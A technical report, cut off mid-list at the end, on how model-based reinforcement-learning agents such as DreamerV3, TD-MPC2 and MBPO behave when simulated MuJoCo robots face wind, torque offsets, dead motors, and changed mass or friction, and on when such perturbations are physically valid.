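# Testing model-based reinforcement-learning agents under sudden physical perturbations

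## Learned world models and the simulated robots they control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state of the agent's body and surroundings, and usually the reward, from the current state and a candidate action. An agent with a good world model can practise or plan inside it, so it needs much less experience in the actual environment. Researchers have developed these agents mostly on simulated robots whose physics stays fixed throughout training and testing. Some researchers now change the physics, with wind, a dead motor or a heavier body, to find out what happens when the robot no longer behaves as the world model predicts.

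### States, actions, returns and the transition model

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state $s$, which for a robot is roughly its joint angles and velocities. The agent picks an action $a$, such as a set of motor torques, receives a reward $r$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$. The transition function $p(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. For a simulated robot this function is the physics, so mass, friction, gravity and motor strength affect the agent only through $p$.

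A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run of the task from reset to end, and the return is the sum of rewards over an episode. In training, agents usually maximise a discounted return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent Dreamer uses $\gamma = 0.997$, so a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

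The value function is the discounted return that the agent can expect from a given state if it follows its policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right], \qquad s_0 = s,\quad a_t \sim \pi,\quad s_{t+1} \sim p.$$

The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity with the first action also fixed. The expectation depends on both $\pi$ and $p$, so a value is correct only for one policy acting under one set of physical laws.

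A model-free agent learns a policy and a value function directly from experience. A model-based agent also fits a transition model, $p_\theta(s',r|s,a)$, to the transitions it has recorded. It can apply this model repeatedly to the model's own outputs to produce a rollout, a predicted sequence of states and rewards. The main attraction is that a model-based agent needs less data. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a model-based agent on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. After 300,000 steps, it performed as well as soft actor-critic, a strong model-free learner, did after 3 million.

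Agents use their learned models in different ways. Dreamer trains a policy on trajectories that the model generates, TD-MPC2 uses the model to search for a good action at every step, and MBPO uses it to generate extra training data for a model-free learner. *DreamerNav*, a 2025 paper on indoor robot navigation, calls TD-MPC2 and the third version of Dreamer the two leading world-model approaches. MBPO is older, but researchers still build on it. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) try to improve its robustness in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

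### Dreamer: a policy trained on imagined trajectories

Google Research's *Introducing Dreamer* described the first version of Dreamer as a repeating cycle of learning a world model, learning behaviour from its predictions, and acting in the environment to collect new experience. DreamerV3, the version in general use, keeps this cycle. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature* in April 2025, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with one configuration on more than 150 tasks, including 20 simulated-robot tasks with joint sensors as input.

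DreamerV3's world model keeps a two-part internal state. One part, $h_t$, is a memory that a recurrent network updates at every step from its previous value and the last action. The other, $z_t$, is a compact random code for what the sensors currently report:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation, and $\hat z_t$ is the model's prediction of the code from memory alone, before the observation arrives. Training pulls the predicted and actual codes closer together. It also teaches the model to use $(h_t, z_t)$ to reconstruct the observation and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

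The second process needs no sensors. Starting from states encoded out of stored experience, a policy network (the actor) picks an action, the model predicts the next code and reward, the actor picks again, and so on over a horizon of 16 steps. Such a multi-step prediction, in which no new observation enters, is an open-loop rollout. Researchers in the Dreamer line speak of imagination. A second network, the critic, learns the value function from these imagined trajectories, so that rewards beyond the horizon still count. Its training target blends predicted rewards with the critic's own estimates,

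$$R_t^{\lambda} = r_t + \gamma c_t\left((1-\lambda)v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right),$$

where $v_t$ is the critic's value, $c_t$ marks whether the episode continues, and $\lambda$ sets the blend. The actor then shifts towards actions that led to higher targets.

When DreamerV3 acts on the robot, it samples actions from the actor without lookahead. The world model still runs because it computes the $h_t$ and $z_t$ that the actor takes as input.

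This line of research has since moved to larger models. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced Dreamer 4, which learns to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone and again trains its behaviour inside the model. DreamerV3 remains the usual point of comparison for robot control in 2026.

### TD-MPC2: planning at every step

The agent in *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) searches for good actions at the moment of decision. It has five learned parts, all plain feed-forward networks. An encoder turns the current state into a latent vector $z$. A dynamics network $d(z,a)$ predicts the next latent vector, a reward network $R(z,a)$ predicts the reward, and a value network $Q(z,a)$ predicts the return from there on. A small policy network proposes actions. Hansen and colleagues train the model to predict the next latent vector,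 the reward and the value rather than to reconstruct observations, because they argue that predicting raw sensor readings far ahead is hard and does not necessarily help control.

At each time step the agent then plans as follows:

1. It encodes the current state.
2. It samples many short action sequences from a normal distribution, and adds some that the policy network proposes.
3. It runs every sequence through the dynamics network and scores it.
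4. It shifts the distribution towards the best-scoring sequences, and repeats the sampling and scoring a fixed number of times.
5. It executes only the first action, then plans afresh from the next observation.

The score of a sequence over a horizon of $H$ steps from time $t$ is

$$\sum_{i=t}^{H-1+t}\gamma^i R(z_i,a_i) + \gamma^{t+H} Q(z_{t+H},a_{t+H}).$$

Without the last term, the planner would optimize only the next few steps. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports that the standard planner tries 512 sequences of 3 steps in each of 6 rounds, which takes 9,216 evaluations of the world model per action.

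The agent has no recurrent memory. Its planner starts each new plan from the previous one, but its encoder uses only the current observation, at least in the usual setting with joint sensors.

In the subtitle of the TD-MPC2 paper, Hansen and colleagues call their world models "robust", meaning that one set of training settings works across 104 different tasks. That is little evidence of how the agents handle changed physics within any one task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control but also lists robustness and deployment reliability as open problems.

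### MBPO: short rollouts for an ordinary learner

Janner and colleagues got their result on Ant with model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). Its world model is an ensemble of networks trained on different resamplings of the same data. Each network outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward. The agent acts in the environment and stores every transition. It then picks stored states at random, runs the current policy from each of them inside the model for $k$ steps, and saves the predicted transitions in a separate store. Soft actor-critic trains on that store. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), MBPO differs from the model-free version only in the source of its training transitions.

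The rollouts are short because prediction errors build up with each step. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule increased the rollout length $k$ from 1 to 15 during training, and fixing $k$ at 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but made worse training data, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate to learn from. Short rollouts also take little compute to produce in bulk, which lets the agent make 20 to 40 policy updates for every step on the robot itself.

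Janner and colleagues back the design with a bound on how far the true return of a policy, $\eta[\pi]$, can fall below its return in the rollout scheme, $\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]$:

$$\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - \eta[\pi] \le \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi + k\,\epsilon_{m'}\right).$$

The quantity $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has moved since it collected the data. The model error, $\epsilon_{m'}$, is the distance between the learned and the true next-state distributions under the current policy. Longer rollouts shrink the first term in the brackets and enlarge the second in proportion to $k$. If the model error is small enough, the best $k$ is above zero and using the model helps. Janner and colleagues first derived a more pessimistic form of the bound, under which it was always best not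 to use the model. They obtained the less pessimistic form by measuring how well models trained on more data generalise to new policies.

### MuJoCo and the three test bodies

Most of the perturbation tests run on MuJoCo, a physics engine that Todorov, Erez and Tassa introduced in 2012. It computes how jointed bodies move under torques, gravity and contact with the ground. A model file describes each robot's parts, joints and motors, and the engine advances the motion in small time steps. Gymnasium, a library maintained by the Farama Foundation, provides these robots as reinforcement-learning tasks. According to the foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the time between two actions is the engine's time step multiplied by the number of engine steps per action.

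The tests repeatedly use three two-dimensional robots. HalfCheetah is a running torso with a front and a back leg. Hopper is a single leg that has to hop. Walker2d, usually called Walker, has two legs and, according to lamour-rl's *MuJoCo Walker2D Environment Documentation*, seven body parts joined by six driven hinges. The figures below for HalfCheetah and Hopper come from the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* and *Hopper* pages. Those for Walker come from the foundation's *MO-Walker2D* page, its main page on the robot and, for the height limits, the documentation of the older library Gym.

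| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven joints | 6: thigh, shin and foot, front and back | 3: thigh, leg, foot | 6: thigh, leg and foot on each side |
| Observations | 17 positions and velocities | 11 positions and velocities | 17 positions and velocities |
| Reward per step | forward speed minus 0.1 × squared action size | 1 for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus 0.001 × squared action size | bonus for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus 0.001 × squared action size |
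| Ends early if | never | height falls to 0.7 or below, or torso tilts 0.2 rad or more | height leaves the range 0.8 to 2, or torso tilts beyond 1 rad |
| Engine steps per action | 5 (0.05 s) | 4 (0.008 s) | 4 |
| Longest episode | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |

Each action is a list of numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques, one per driven joint. The observations leave out the robot's horizontal position, so the agent cannot tell how far it has run.

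The rule for ending an episode affects how scores should be read. A HalfCheetah that trips and slides on its back loses speed but keeps collecting whatever reward it can for the rest of its 50 simulated seconds. A Hopper's episode ends when it tilts too far, so it earns nothing for the remaining steps. But a Hopper that stands upright for the full 1,000 steps without hopping earns close to 1,000.

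The robots also differ in how much time each step covers. DreamerV3's 16 imagined steps span 0.8 seconds for the cheetah and about 0.13 seconds for the hopper, while TD-MPC2's three planned steps span 0.15 and 0.024 seconds.

Hansen et al. and Hafner et al. reported their robot results on a different collection, the DeepMind Control Suite. Its versions of the cheetah, hopper and walker have different reward rules, so returns from the two collections are not comparable.

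### A cheetah whose front foot motor dies

Suppose that a trained HalfCheetah is 500 steps into an episode, running well, when the motor at its front foot stops working. Gospodinov, Shaj and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive World Models*, include this kind of failure in their tests: they deactivate one of the six motors at random, and the agent's commands to it have no further effect. The front foot takes the last of the six action components, $a_5$ when counting from zero. If a dead motor simply exerts no torque, the robot now follows

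$$p_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s, a_0,\dots,a_4,a_5) = p(s' \mid s, a_0,\dots,a_4,0).$$

The motor's condition is a hidden parameter, a physical quantity that affects the dynamics but is not among the agent's 17 observations. The fault does not change the task, since the reward is still forward speed minus a small penalty for effort.

However, everything the agent has learned is still based on the old $p$. The dynamics network predicts a push from the front foot that no longer occurs. The reward network is also wrong, even though the reward rule has not changed, because it predicts the cheetah's speed before the movement has taken place. The value function still gives a stride about to land on the front foot the same value as on the nominal robot (the one with unperturbed physics). The policy still times the other five motors to fit a push from the sixth.

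Model-free agents also have the last two of these problems. Soft actor-critic, for example, has a policy and a value function that both encode the physics it trained on. A model-based agent has the additional problem that its other parts depend on an explicit model of the old physics. How soon that model affects the robot's movements varies a lot between designs.

TD-MPC2 can plan badly from its first decision after the failure, because it still scores candidate action sequences with the old dynamics, reward and value networks. A sequence that relies on the front foot scores as well as it did before, so it can outscore one that would move the damaged cheetah faster. A new observation arrives 0.05 seconds later, and the next plan starts from the true posture, but the planner still uses the same networks. Since the agent has no memory, it makes essentially the same plan for a healthy cheetah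 and a damaged one in the same posture.

DreamerV3 does not search through its model when it acts, so the model's outdated physics affects its actions through the actor's input. After the perturbation, the recurrent network still computes $h_t$ as it did on the healthy robot, but the code it predicts from $h_t$ no longer matches the code computed from the sensor readings. Some information about this mismatch can enter the recurrent memory at the following steps. Whether the actor can use it probably depends on whether its training included anything similar.

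Standard MBPO acts with its policy network alone, so with learning switched off, the world model's error does no further harm, and MBPO is in the same position as soft actor-critic. Problems start if learning continues, because new transitions come from a damaged cheetah while the replay buffer is still full of healthy ones, and the ensemble trains on both with no input to tell them apart. The policy then gets its 20 to 40 updates per step from whatever mixture the ensemble learns. The failure immediately raises $\epsilon_{m'}$ in the bound above, because the true dynamics have changed and the network's weights have not, and the argument for $k$ above zero depends on that error being small. Janner and colleagues estimate model error from the loss on held-out data, so the estimate will stay low as long as nearly all of that data comes from the healthy robot.

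## How wind, torque offsets, dead actuators and changed mass are simulated, and when they are physically valid

Disabling the cheetah's front-foot motor removed one torque from its equation of motion and changed nothing else. Wind, torque offsets and changed mass enter that equation at other points, and where a perturbation enters largely determines whether the robot's motors can cancel it.

### The equation of motion

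According to MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, MuJoCo works out accelerations by balancing inertia against applied and constraint forces. With the external forces written out separately, the equation is

$$M(q)\,\dot v + c(q,v) = \tau_{\text{passive}} + \tau_{\text{motor}} + \tau_{\text{added}} + \sum_b J_b^{\top} w_b + J^{\top} f.$$

The vectors $q$ and $v$ hold the robot's positions and velocities. The inertia matrix $M$ depends on the mass and shape of every body part, and $c$ contains the gravity, Coriolis and centrifugal forces. The right side contains the forces from the joints' springs and dampers and from the motors, any torque a tester adds, an external force and torque $w_b$ on each body part $b$, and the constraint forces $f$, which come mainly from ground contact and joint limits. The Jacobian matrices $J_b$ and $J$ convert $w_b$ and $f$ into their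 effect along each of the robot's possible movements.

*ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a world model that adapts to changed dynamics, lists HalfCheetah's nine velocities. Three are for the torso's forward, vertical and pitching motion, and six are for the hinges. The equation of motion therefore has nine rows, and the motors act directly on only the six hinge rows. The forward row is Newton's second law for the whole robot. Joint torques cancel out of it, so the cheetah can speed up or resist a push only through its contact with the ground.

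| Perturbation | Term that changes | MuJoCo quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | $w_b$ | `xfrc_applied` |
| Torque offset | $\tau_{\text{added}}$ | `qfrc_applied` |
| Dead motor | one entry of $\tau_{\text{motor}}$ becomes zero | `ctrl` held at zero, or gain set to zero in `actuator_gainprm` |
| Weakened motor | one entry of $\tau_{\text{motor}}$ shrinks | `actuator_gainprm` |
| Locked joint | $J^{\top}f$ gains a constraint | `eq_active` |
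| Changed mass and inertia | $M$ and $c$ | `body_mass`, `body_inertia` |
| Changed ground friction | the limit on sideways contact force in $f$ | `geom_friction` |

### Wind as a force on each body part

To simulate wind, a tester writes a force for each body part into `xfrc_applied`. According to the *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation, the engine applies this force at the part's centre of mass and never overwrites the value, so setting it once produces a steady wind. Gospodinov and colleagues draw a random force between −10 and 10 N for each part of HalfCheetah, with or against its movement.

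The drag from real wind grows with the exposed area and with the square of the air's speed relative to the body, so a tailwind pushes a running robot less than a headwind does. A fixed 10 N force is the same on a foot as on the torso, whatever the robot is doing, and it is large for a small limb. A cheetah model file hosted on Hugging Face, written in the style of the DeepMind Control Suite, describes the front shin as a capsule about 9 cm wide and 30 cm long. With a drag coefficient of 1, air would have to move at about 25 m/s, which is storm force, to push on the shin with 10 N.

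Sideways wind has no effect on any of the three test robots, because they are two-dimensional and all their hinges turn about the same sideways axis. A sideways force can only produce sideways motion, or rotation about the forward and vertical axes, and the equation has no rows for those motions. The column of $J_b^{\top}$ for the sideways direction is therefore zero, so the force is multiplied by zero before the engine computes any acceleration. Gospodinov and colleagues describe their wind as three-dimensional forces, so one of the three numbers drawn for each part has no effect on these robots, though it would on Ant or a three-dimensional humanoid.

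Wind also does little to the joints. Given the lengths in the same model file, 10 N on the shin and 10 N on the foot together put at most about 4 Nm on the front shin's hinge, whose motor can produce 60 Nm. Wind mainly affects the forward row, where the pushes on all the parts add up.

A tester can also let the wind drift. In a random-walk wind, the force at each step is the previous force plus a small random change, clipped to a maximum:

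$$F_{t+1} = \text{clip}(F_t + \delta_t,\,-F_{\max},\,F_{\max}).$$

A force that follows a random walk poses a different problem from one that the tester draws once and holds. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in events. Uncertainty about a constant unknown wind is purely epistemic, because a few transitions are enough to estimate the wind and the estimate stays accurate. Uncertainty about independent gusts at every step is purely aleatoric. A random walk involves both, since the agent can estimate the present force but not the next change.

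### Torque offsets and the control limit

A torque offset enters the same rows of the equations of motion as the motor torques. If the motor at joint $i$ can produce up to $T_i$, the agent can cancel an offset $d_i$ exactly by commanding an extra $-d_i$ whenever $|d_i| \le T_i$. Gospodinov and colleagues add random torques of −20 to 20 Nm to the torques produced by the agent's actions.

A tester can program a torque offset in two ways, which give different results when the agent is already at full power. If the tester writes the offset into `qfrc_applied`, all of it always acts on the robot. If the tester adds it to the motor command, MuJoCo clips the sum to the permitted range, because control clamping is on unless the user sets the disable flag listed in MuJoCo's *API Reference*. An offset of half the motor's range then has no effect if the agent is already pushing at full strength in the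 same direction. Gospodinov and colleagues give their offset range in newton-metres and describe the offset as an addition to the joint torques, which suggests the first method.

### Dead, weakened and locked

Three faults sound alike but have different mechanics. A dead motor produces no torque, but its joint can still turn. A weakened motor produces a fraction of the torque the agent commands. A locked joint cannot turn, although it can carry load.

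MuJoCo computes the force $p$ of an ordinary actuator from the command $u$ and from the actuator's length $l$ and velocity $\dot l$:

$$p = a\,u + b_0 + b_1 l + b_2 \dot l.$$

HalfCheetah has plain torque motors, for which only the gain $a$ is non-zero. Setting $a$ to zero or holding $u$ at zero disables the motor, but the joint's own spring keeps working. In the Hugging Face file, the front foot has a spring of 60 Nm per radian and can turn 28° either way. At either limit, the spring pulls back with about 29 Nm, almost as much as the motor's maximum of 30 Nm. The foot can therefore still support some weight after its motor fails.

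The choice between the two methods can affect the score because HalfCheetah's reward includes a penalty for effort. If a tester sets the gain to zero, commands to the dead motor still reduce the reward by up to 0.1 per step, or 100 over a full episode. Zeroing the command before the environment computes the reward removes this penalty.

Brito and McNamee (2025), in *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation*, weaken or strengthen every motor at once by multiplying each command by $1+p_j$, with $p_j$ drawn between −0.5 and 0.5 for each motor. The agent can restore the original torque by dividing its command by $1+p_j$, as long as the result is within the allowed range. The robots accept commands up to ±2, but training penalises the part of any command beyond ±0.5. A policy trained this way mostly uses small commands, so it can double them when a motor loses half its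 strength.

Weakening an actuator takes more care when the action is a target position instead of a torque, as it is for the Hopper and the robot arms of Zhang and colleagues. A simple position servo has $a = k$ and $b_1 = -k$, so it pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, with force $k(u-l)$. Halving both $a$ and $b_1$ weakens the servo but keeps the same target. Halving only $a$ makes the servo pull towards half the target, which is a calibration error rather than a loss of strength.

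To simulate a locked joint, the tester defines an equality constraint in the robot's model file and switches it on during the run with `eq_active`. The constraint holds the joint at a fixed offset from its angle in the model's initial configuration. The tester has to set this offset to match the joint's current angle before switching the lock on, because an offset of zero would make the solver pull the joint back to its initial angle. According to MuJoCo's documentation, removing the joint from the model is a better way to lock it. However, removal also shortens the position and velocity vectors that the agent observes, so they would no longer fit a trained network's input.

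Researchers testing model-based agents mostly simulate a dead motor. Following earlier work, Zhang and colleagues set the torque to zero at one HalfCheetah joint, chosen from five of its six. Gospodinov and colleagues choose from all six.

### Mass, inertia and friction

A change of mass affects both terms on the left of the equation. $M$ changes because a heavier part is harder to accelerate, and $c$ changes because gravity pulls on it more. Suppose that a part of mass $m$ becomes $k$ times as heavy, with its inertia scaled to match. For the motion of its centre of mass, this is the same as adding a force

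$$F = (k-1)\,m\,(g - \ddot x),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $\ddot x$ is the part's own acceleration, and both are vectors. For a part at rest with $k = 2.5$, the extra force is one and a half times the part's old weight, pointing down. When the part accelerates upwards, as in a hop, the extra force grows. A steady downward push on the same part would imitate the heavier robot while it stands and would get the hop wrong.

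The same rearrangement works for any change of parameters. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) split every term of the equation into its nominal value and a deviation, and move the deviations to the right-hand side:

$$\tau_{\text{equivalent}} = \Delta\tau_{\text{motor}} - \left(\Delta M\,\dot v + \Delta c + \Delta\tau_{\text{contact}}\right).$$

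(The paper prints the motor term with a minus sign, but its definitions give a plus.) The perturbed robot moves exactly as the nominal robot would under this extra torque, which generally depends on the state and motion. A constant torque offset is the special case in which the extra torque depends on neither.

Cha and colleagues use the result to argue that changing a simulator's parameters is a limited way of imitating reality. Standard parameters cannot produce motor cogging or gear hysteresis, for instance. They instead add the output of a small neural network, capped at a fixed maximum, to the joint torques, and redraw the network's weights at random for every episode.

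Papers use the word "friction" for several things. Gospodinov and colleagues call their wind forces "wind friction". On Walker they also vary contact friction, the coefficient $\mu$ that limits the sideways force at a foot to $\mu$ times the force pressing it down. Zhang and colleagues vary contact friction on Hopper. On the arms they vary joint friction, a resistance inside the hinge that does not depend on load.

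Contact friction affects the motion only when a foot is about to slip. If a gait never needs a sideways force of more than half the downward force, every coefficient above 0.5 produces the same motion. A uniform draw from Gospodinov and colleagues' range of 0.1 to 3.9 falls below 0.5 about one time in ten. Unless one of the two touching surfaces has priority, MuJoCo uses the larger of their coefficients, so lowering only the feet's coefficient has no further effect once it is below the floor's.

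### The ranges

Some tests apply a single fixed change instead of a random one. For example, *Provably Efficient Model-based Policy Adaptation* (Song, Mavalankar et al., 2020) includes a HalfCheetah with 1.5 times its training mass.

| Test | Robot | Perturbation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospodinov and colleagues | HalfCheetah | Wind | −10 to 10 N on each body part |
| | HalfCheetah | Torque offset | −20 to 20 Nm |
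| | HalfCheetah | Dead motor | one of six |
| | Hopper | Mass and inertia of a random number of parts | × 0.1 to 2.5 |
| | Walker | Ground friction | 0.1 to 3.9 (feet 1.9 by default) |
| Brito and McNamee | Walker, Humanoid | Strength of each motor | × 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | HalfCheetah | Dead motor | one of five |
| | HalfCheetah | Torso mass, joint damping, gravity | each × 0.30 to 3.38 |
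| | Hopper | Torso mass | unchanged, or × 1.3 to 2.5 |
| | Hopper | Ground friction | × 0.1 to 3 |
| | Hopper | Motor strength | unchanged, or × 0.6 to 1.4 |
| | Panda arm | Payload | none, or 0.5 to 2.5 kg |
| | UR5e arm | Payload | none, or 1 to 4 kg |
| | Both arms | Joint friction | × 0.1 to 3 |
| | Both arms | Motor strength | unchanged, or × 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Song and colleagues | HalfCheetah | Mass | × 1.5 |

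Similar ranges can produce quite different robots, depending on how the factors are sampled. Zhang and colleagues sample the HalfCheetah factors as $1.5^{u}$ with $u$ uniform between −3 and 3, so a halving is as likely as a doubling. If the Hopper factors of Gospodinov and colleagues are uniform over 0.1 to 2.5, five draws in eight make a part heavier. Zhang and colleagues also add short disturbances, such as a pull of 5 to 25 N on an arm's tool for 4 to 12 steps, to test whether a model treats a brief disturbance as a lasting change.

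Gospodinov and colleagues write that they chose their perturbation values so that MuJoCo's models "remained valid" while still challenging trained agents. They describe no check of validity, and "valid" could mean several things. In this report, a perturbation is physically valid if the simulator handles it soundly, a real body could undergo it, and the robot can still do its task. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

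### Keeping the simulation sound

Applying forces and changing commands is safe, because both are ordinary inputs to the engine. Editing the robot's model is riskier. MuJoCo computes some constants from the masses, inertias and joint positions when it loads a model, and it does not update them automatically. According to MuJoCo's documentation, a tester who changes mass or inertia during a run has to call `mj_setConst` to update the quantities that depend on them. Without the call, the physics may change in ways the tester did not intend. Changing the size of a body part during a run is unsafe, so a tester who wants a longer leg has to edit the model's specification and recompile it. This may be one reason why the table includes many mass changes but no changes in limb length.

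Lightening a body can also make the simulation unstable. A joint with spring stiffness $k$ and inertia $I$ tends to swing at frequency $\omega = \sqrt{k/I}$, and an undamped spring under the engine's basic integration scheme is stable only if the time step $h$ is below $2/\omega$. For the cheetah's front foot, with $k = 60$ Nm per radian and $h = 0.01$ s, the inertia must therefore be more than $kh^2/4 = 0.0015$ kg m². If the inertia is scaled by 0.1, its original value must be more than ten times this minimum. Damping widens the margin somewhat, and a shorter time step widens it a lot but slows the simulation. Contacts have a similar limit, and by default MuJoCo keeps the time constant of its soft contacts at no less than two time steps, which is 0.02 s for the cheetah.

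A test may continue after the simulation becomes unstable. MuJoCo checks positions, velocities and accelerations at every step, and if a value is invalid or too large, it automatically resets the simulation, returning the robot to its starting posture mid-episode. The reset also clears the stored inputs, including any wind, so the agent continues on an unperturbed robot unless the tester writes the wind again at every step. The episode's return is still included in the average. Testers can detect these resets by counting MuJoCo's instability warnings, then discard the affected episodes.

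An ordinary reset between episodes removes any wind the tester has set but keeps a changed mass, because the engine stores applied forces and masses in separate data structures and resets only the one holding forces. If the tester's code then scales the current mass instead of a saved copy of the original, the factors multiply. Two draws of 2.5 in a row give a part 6.25 times its original mass, far outside the stated range, and nothing in the output would show it.

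### Bodies that could exist

Mass must be positive, and inertia must be consistent with it. Inertia is the sum of each bit of mass times its squared distance from the axis, so if a limb keeps its shape and becomes uniformly denser, its mass and inertia grow by the same factor. Gospodinov and colleagues scale the two together on Hopper. If the nominal hopper has the density of water, their range corresponds to densities from 100 kg/m³, like a rigid foam, to 2,500 kg/m³, like glass.

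Scaling mass alone is legitimate, according to MuJoCo, but it implies that the mass is distributed differently within the part. The effective radius of the mass is $\sqrt{I/m}$. If a tester cuts the mass to a tenth and leaves the inertia unchanged, this radius grows by a factor of about 3.2, which can put most of the mass outside the surface of the limb. The simulator would still accept such a limb, but nobody could build it in the same shape.

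Inertias also have to satisfy a triangle inequality. A body has three principal moments of inertia, one about each of three perpendicular axes, and none can exceed the sum of the other two:

$$I_x + I_y = \int (x^2 + y^2 + 2z^2)\,dm \;\ge\; \int (x^2+y^2)\,dm = I_z.$$

Scaling all three principal moments of inertia by the same factor preserves the triangle inequality, but scaling them by separate random factors can violate it, giving moments that no distribution of mass could produce.

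The friction and wind settings are less clearly realistic. Rubber on dry concrete has a friction coefficient of around 1, so Walker's default of 1.9 is already high, and 3.9 would need something close to an adhesive. The high values probably don't distort results much, because extra grip changes little for a foot that was not slipping. The 10 N winds are possible but correspond to a storm. Robot arms ordinarily carry payloads of a few kilograms, and the real flight recordings that Zhang and colleagues use include engine and control-surface failures on a fixed-wing aircraft.

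### Whether the robot can still do the task

The simulation engine multiplies each of the cheetah's actions, which never exceed 1, by the motor's gear, so the gear gives the maximum torque. The Farama Foundation's page on the cheetah lists the actions in newton-metres, which would wrongly imply that a 20 Nm offset is twenty times stronger than any motor. The Hugging Face file lists the gears of its cheetah, so the effect of a 20 Nm offset on that model can be calculated. Gymnasium's cheetah has the same six motors, but some of its gears may differ.

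| Joint | Maximum torque | 20 Nm as a share of it | Share of original torque range still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back thigh | 120 Nm | 17% | 92% |
| Back shin | 90 Nm | 22% | 89% |
| Back foot | 60 Nm | 33% | 83% |
| Front thigh | 90 Nm | 22% | 89% |
| Front shin | 60 Nm | 33% | 83% |
| Front foot | 30 Nm | 67% | 67% |

The last column follows from the control limits. With an offset $d$, a motor of strength $T$ can produce net torques from $-T+d$ to $T+d$, which covers a share $1-|d|/2T$ of the original range. For example, the front foot can still push with up to 30 Nm in the direction of the offset but with only 10 Nm against it. Every joint can cancel the largest offset, so the cheetah should still be able to run, except with strides that need nearly full torque against the offset. The front foot loses by far the largest share of its torque range, so a test that draws offsets from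 the same interval for all joints is much harsher, in relative terms, on this small motor than on the thighs.

Wind force has to be compared with the agent's weight. The cheetah has seven body parts, a torso and six leg segments. If its total mass is 14 kg, it weighs 137 N, and a force of 10 N on every part in the same direction adds up to 70 N, just over half its weight. To run at constant speed into that wind, its feet must push backward on the ground with an average of 70 N over a stride, while the ground supports an average of 137 N, so the friction coefficient must be at least 0.51. On a more slippery floor, the wind would push the cheetah backward whatever its motors did. If the force on each part is drawn independently, the total is rarely this large. It is typically about 15 N, or 11% of the weight, which the cheetah should be able to run against.

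For mass changes, the relevant quantity is torque relative to weight. A Hopper with the mass of every part multiplied by 2.5 has 40% of its original strength for its weight, because its motors have not changed. With every mass multiplied by 0.1, it is ten times as strong for its weight, and an action that used to produce a normal hop would launch it. The light Hopper can still do the task, but it needs much gentler commands.

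Two papers turn the idea of remaining achievable into a formal assumption. Song and colleagues assume that for every state $s$ and action $a$ on the original robot there is some action $a'$ on the changed robot with nearly the same outcome:

$$\left\lVert f^{(s)}(\cdot\mid s,a) - f^{(t)}(\cdot\mid s,a')\right\rVert \le \epsilon_{s,a},$$

where $f^{(s)}$ and $f^{(t)}$ are the next-state distributions before and after the change. A torque offset meets this condition with no error as long as the motors have the strength to cancel it. So does a weakened motor, again within the control limits. A dead motor does not, because no command can replace its torque. Wind generally does not either, since it acts on the torso's three rows and the agent has no motors there. For the heavier cheetah, the evidence is experimental. The original policy did poorly on it, and a policy that Song and colleagues adapted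 recovered a gait close to the original one.

The assumption is stricter than a tester needs, because it requires the robot to reproduce its old movements. A cheetah with a dead foot motor may still run well with a different gait. Gospodinov and colleagues suggest that a vanilla agent may cope with their dynamics changes because the best behaviour still visits the same states, and only the way of reaching them changes. That is plausible for torque offsets but doubtful for a dead motor or a hopper with a heavy foot, where the best gait probably passes through different postures.

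Brito and McNamee assume a minimum of control authority, a lower limit $\alpha$ on how strongly any change of action affects the predicted next state. Under this and some further assumptions, the error between the predicted and actual motion settles to at most

$$\sqrt{\epsilon^2 + P^2/\alpha^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the model's error and $P$ the largest perturbation. The less authority the agent has, the larger the error that remains. On a robot with a dead motor, one action has no effect, so the true $\alpha$ is zero and the bound says nothing. The assumption concerns the learned model, however, and a model from before the failure would still contain the old authority. The fault would then appear as a large $\epsilon$. Their own tests never weaken a motor by more than half, which keeps them away from this case, and they acknowledge that authority may be lacking in more complex or underactuated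 systems.

MuJoCo has a tool that would let testers check a range before they use it. Its inverse dynamics function takes positions, velocities and accelerations and returns the forces that must have produced them. A tester could:

1. record a good run on the nominal robot;
2. apply the perturbation to the model;
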